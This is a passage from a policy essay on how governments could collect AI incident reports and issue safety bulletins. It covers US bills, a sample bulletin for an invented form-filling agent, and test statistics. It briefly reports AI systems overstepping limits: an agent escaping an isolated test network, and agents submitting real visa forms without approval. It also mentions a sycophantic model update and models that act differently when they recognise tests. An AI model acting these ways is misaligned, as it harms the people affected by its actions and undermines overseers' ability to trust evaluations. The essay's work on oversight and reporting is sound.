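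Near misses are especially useful for warnings because officials can act on them before anyone is harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident, though it found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. Hoefer adds that a large collection of reports could show which alarming events rarely lead to harm. Officials could then leave those out of their bulletins.

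A safe harbour addresses the fear that a candid report will become evidence in a lawsuit. But companies follow voluntary warnings partly because ignoring them is legally risky, as it was for Equifax. If a company could escape liability for an incident by reporting it, it would have less reason to act on the next warning. The protection should therefore cover only the report and leave the company liable for its conduct.

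IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposed safe harbours, and a different incentive that wouldn't affect anyone's right to sue. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The deposit would have to be large to matter to a company with billions in revenue.

Companies may also be more candid with an agency that can't punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine safety-critical industries and compared reporting systems run by regulators with those run by other agencies. In American aviation, for example, pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA instead of the FAA. NIST could play a similar role for AI, since it develops standards and doesn't prosecute anyone.

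GovAI's last recommendation is to follow up on repairs. The DC-10 cargo door case showed that this takes more than paperwork. For an AI model, someone would have to test whether the behaviour had stopped.

### The proposals in Congress

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, almost four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. He said the bill would ensure that the government "has the information needed to act quickly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

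The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department decide which models and developers to cover. Developers would have seven days to report events such as theft of a model's files, or attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access. They would also have to report some dangerous capabilities, such as a new ability to help people build biological weapons, even if nobody had used those capabilities. Fines could reach $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation.

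The bill covers some near misses, but only where something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. It also excludes behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to provoke it, if the model isn't in production use and the behaviour isn't evidence of what it would do in production. The Hugging Face break-in would probably still count, because the test was supposed to measure hacking inside an isolated network. The 20 visa applications are a harder case because the model wasn't obviously evading anyone and the applications posed little apparent risk to national security or public safety.

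The legal protection in Moran's bill is sensible. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and governments couldn't use it to regulate or punish that developer. A victim could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. But victims who never detected the intrusion may have no other evidence, so the protection would keep some of them from winning in court.

The bill has no clause on public warnings. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about reports of imminent or ongoing serious danger within 48 hours, and about other reports within 30 days. Reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The bill's limits on using reports wouldn't stop agencies from using them to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to public safety, and officials could argue that a bulletin does that, though a company would have no duty to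 answer the bulletin.

LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477 and shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day Moran introduced it.

Other lawmakers want a board to investigate incidents. Senator Ed Markey introduced one such bill in September. It would create a five-member board with subpoena power to examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board would not assign legal fault. It could give agencies much better evidence for a warning, but Johnson's account mentions no duty for companies to respond to its findings.

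In November, a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed a cyber and AI review board, safeguards for federal AI agents, and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board with the power to investigate would still need separate authority to require a company to respond to its recommendations.

A board also needs a secure legal basis. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated serious hacks, was based on a 2021 executive order. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) recommended changes for Congress to make when writing the board into law, partly to protect it from political pressure. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members. ExecutiveGov reported that four Democratic senators later defended the board as vital to national security.

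Two further bills would go beyond advice:

- The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require reports within 72 hours, and three of its four triggers need no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Large developers would also need annual independent audits and would have to publish redacted results, as Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) says that developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models.

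By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 2 December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson (2026), *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

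### Making a company answer

Congress could require companies to answer a bulletin without requiring them to follow it. American transport safety already works partly this way. The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each one addressed to the department, which includes the FAA. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal.

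That duty falls on a government department. An AI law would have to put it on private companies, and the deadline should be much shorter than 90 days because a developer can change a hosted model overnight. Ten days would probably be enough for a company to decide what to do.

A duty to reply would have helped the FAA find out how many airlines had followed its 2018 fuel switch bulletin. It would also give companies a reason to take the warning seriously, because a written refusal would look bad in court if the same fault later hurt someone. And it would prevent what happened in January 2026, when X left Japan's inquiry about Grok unanswered for at least a week.

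A company can reply to a recommendation and then do nothing, so an AI agency should count a recommendation as complete only when someone has checked the repair. The agency could also track how many of its recommendations recipients adopt, as the NTSB does. But it shouldn't judge itself by that figure, because it could get a high rate by asking only for easy changes.

### A sample bulletin

Suppose that an invented company, Brightwater, sells an agent called Clerk that fills in forms. Customers can ask it to complete a practice copy first. When the copy fails to load, Clerk sometimes finds the real form online and submits it, much as Anthropic's model did with the visa applications. An official bulletin of 12 March might contain the following:

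| Item | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Affected versions | Clerk 4.0 to 4.2, all on Brightwater's servers. Version 3 did not show the fault in tests. |
| Behaviour | If a practice form fails to load, Clerk may submit the real form without asking. |
| Evidence | Complaints from two public offices, Brightwater's logs, and 600 tests by this agency. |
| Observed rate | 18 of 600 tests with a failed practice copy (3%; 95% confidence interval 1.9% to 4.7%). Practice copies fail in about 1 in 300 tasks, so the estimated overall rate is 1 in 10,000. |
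| Severity | Moderate. False applications waste officials' time and may harm the people they name. High for forms that move money or start legal proceedings. |
| Developer | By 14 March, block all submissions that a person hasn't approved. Notify everyone who received a false form. Publish a reply by 22 March, with reasons for refusing any step. |
| Deployers | Switch off automatic submission now. Search your records since 2 February for forms that nobody approved. |
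| Users | Don't let Clerk submit forms unattended. Withdraw any form you didn't approve. |
| Recipients of forms | Contact Brightwater's incident desk about suspicious forms. Don't act on one until you have confirmed it with the person named. |
| Not yet known | Whether Clerk makes the same mistake with emails or payments. |
| Next review | 26 March, or earlier if the evidence changes. |

The bulletin names the product, which the Australian Signals Directorate didn't do in its August notice about the gym booking. Its instructions are specific because, in Britain and Korea, drug warnings changed prescribing most when they set clear restrictions. It has a row for recipients because a passport office or police force may have to deal with the agent's mistakes without having used the agent.

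For Clerk, the developer's row matters most. Brightwater could put the approval step on its own servers, outside the model, so that it would work even if the model didn't follow its instructions. If Clerk were an open-weight model, Brightwater couldn't impose the step on existing copies, and the bulletin would need to include directions for each deployer to add it.

The rate and the list of unknowns help readers judge how much disruption the warning justifies. A 3% failure rate in one unusual situation is very different from a 3% failure rate across all tasks. Because the German letters had surprising results, the agency should also test the wording on a few deployers before publication if it has time.

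### How many clean tests show that a fix works

If Clerk does 10 million tasks a day, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means it will submit about 1,000 unwanted forms a day.

Brightwater then announces a fix, and the agency runs some tests to check it. Seeing no failures doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is:

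chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)^*n*

Even if Brightwater had changed nothing, 1,000 random tasks would produce no failures about 90% of the time. To get an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence, set the chance to 5% and solve for *p*. When *p* is small, the answer is approximately:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded from 2.996. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 tests with no failures. With one failure, it would need about 47,000 tests in total to support the same limit.

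| Rate the agency wants to rule out | Clean tests needed | Daily failures at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 |

The rate in the first row, 1 in 10,000, was Clerk's rate before the fix, so thirty thousand clean tests would show that Clerk had probably improved, but not that the problem was nearly gone.

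The agency would need far fewer tests if it tested only the situation that causes the fault. Practice copies fail in only 1 in 300 tasks, but the agency can make the copy fail in every test. A hundred clean tests would then support a failure rate below 3% in that situation, or 1 in 10,000 overall, and 10,000 clean tests would support an overall rate below 1 in 1 million. This relies on the agency having found the right trigger. If Clerk also submits real forms when a customer's instructions are ambiguous, tests with failed practice copies could miss that problem.

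The tests also have to be varied. Thirty thousand attempts at the same tax form would mostly show how Clerk handles that form.

### When the model can recognise a test

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

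Suppose Clerk recognises 90% of the agency's tests as tests and never submits a real form during them. Only the other 10% provide information about the fault, so the agency needs 300,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. If Clerk recognises every test, no number is enough. The agency usually won't know what share the model recognises, so it can't simply correct for it.

This can happen even if the model isn't hiding anything. A test form might have an odd web address or a made-up applicant, and Clerk might have learned during training to be more careful when it sees such details. Brightwater could then retrain Clerk until the fault no longer appears in tests, even though it still occurs in the product.

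Records of real use avoid this problem. At 10 million tasks a day, Clerk completes 30,000 in less than five minutes, but the failures among them are hard to find. If Brightwater's monitor catches 80% of the fake failures that the agency plants in a copy of the records, the upper bound rises to 3 ÷ (0.8 × *n*), and about 37,500 apparently clean tasks would be needed instead of 30,000. Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones, so this correction is probably too small.

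A sensible procedure would combine the two methods. The agency could use targeted tests to find out quickly whether the repair works at all, then lower the severity of its bulletin after a few weeks of clean records from real customers. It should repeat the targeted tests whenever Brightwater releases a new version.

### Publishing now, later or privately

Some bulletins would help attackers, such as a warning about a phrase that reliably switches off a model's safeguards. In such cases, the agency could tell the developer first, wait for a fix, and then publish, as people who find software flaws commonly do. A warning about Clerk's failed practice forms would be fairly safe to publish, because an outsider gains little from making it submit the wrong form.

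The wait should have a fixed end, or the developer could delay the warning by delaying the repair. For a hosted model, a few days may be enough, since OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within about five days. During the 15 days' notice that section 6(b) normally gives a manufacturer, Clerk could submit another 15,000 unwanted forms. The case for keeping the phrase secret is also weaker if attackers are already using it.

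Delaying disclosure until the developer publishes a fix works badly for open-weight models because old copies remain in use afterward. The agency could describe the danger and the remedy but leave out the phrase that triggers the behavior, though deployers would then have trouble testing their own copies. It might give the full details only to deployers it can identify.

Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a private channel for warnings. They have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* for getting timely, actionable information to the right people.

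A private notice would suit a fault in test networks that only a handful of companies run, but it wouldn't help the State Department or anyone else affected by the fault. Smaller developers might not get the notice, and outsiders couldn't check whether the recipients responded. OpenAI's public disclosure in July prompted Anthropic's review within two days. A private message might have prompted it too, but the rest of the industry would have had less reason to conduct similar reviews.

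False alarms can also do harm, because a hospital or bank that switches off an agent may have nobody available to do the work. Officials can limit the damage by asking for less when the evidence is weak. For example, before telling deployers to stop using the agent, they could ask them to approve each form by hand for a week, which is inconvenient but easy to reverse.

Too many alerts would also be a problem, even if all were accurate, because developers' tests could turn up far more odd behaviours than anyone has time to read about. An AI agency could be as selective as CISA is with software flaws and issue a bulletin only when a behaviour has occurred outside a test, or probably will, and someone besides the developer needs to act. It could put the other reports in a searchable database for researchers and developers.
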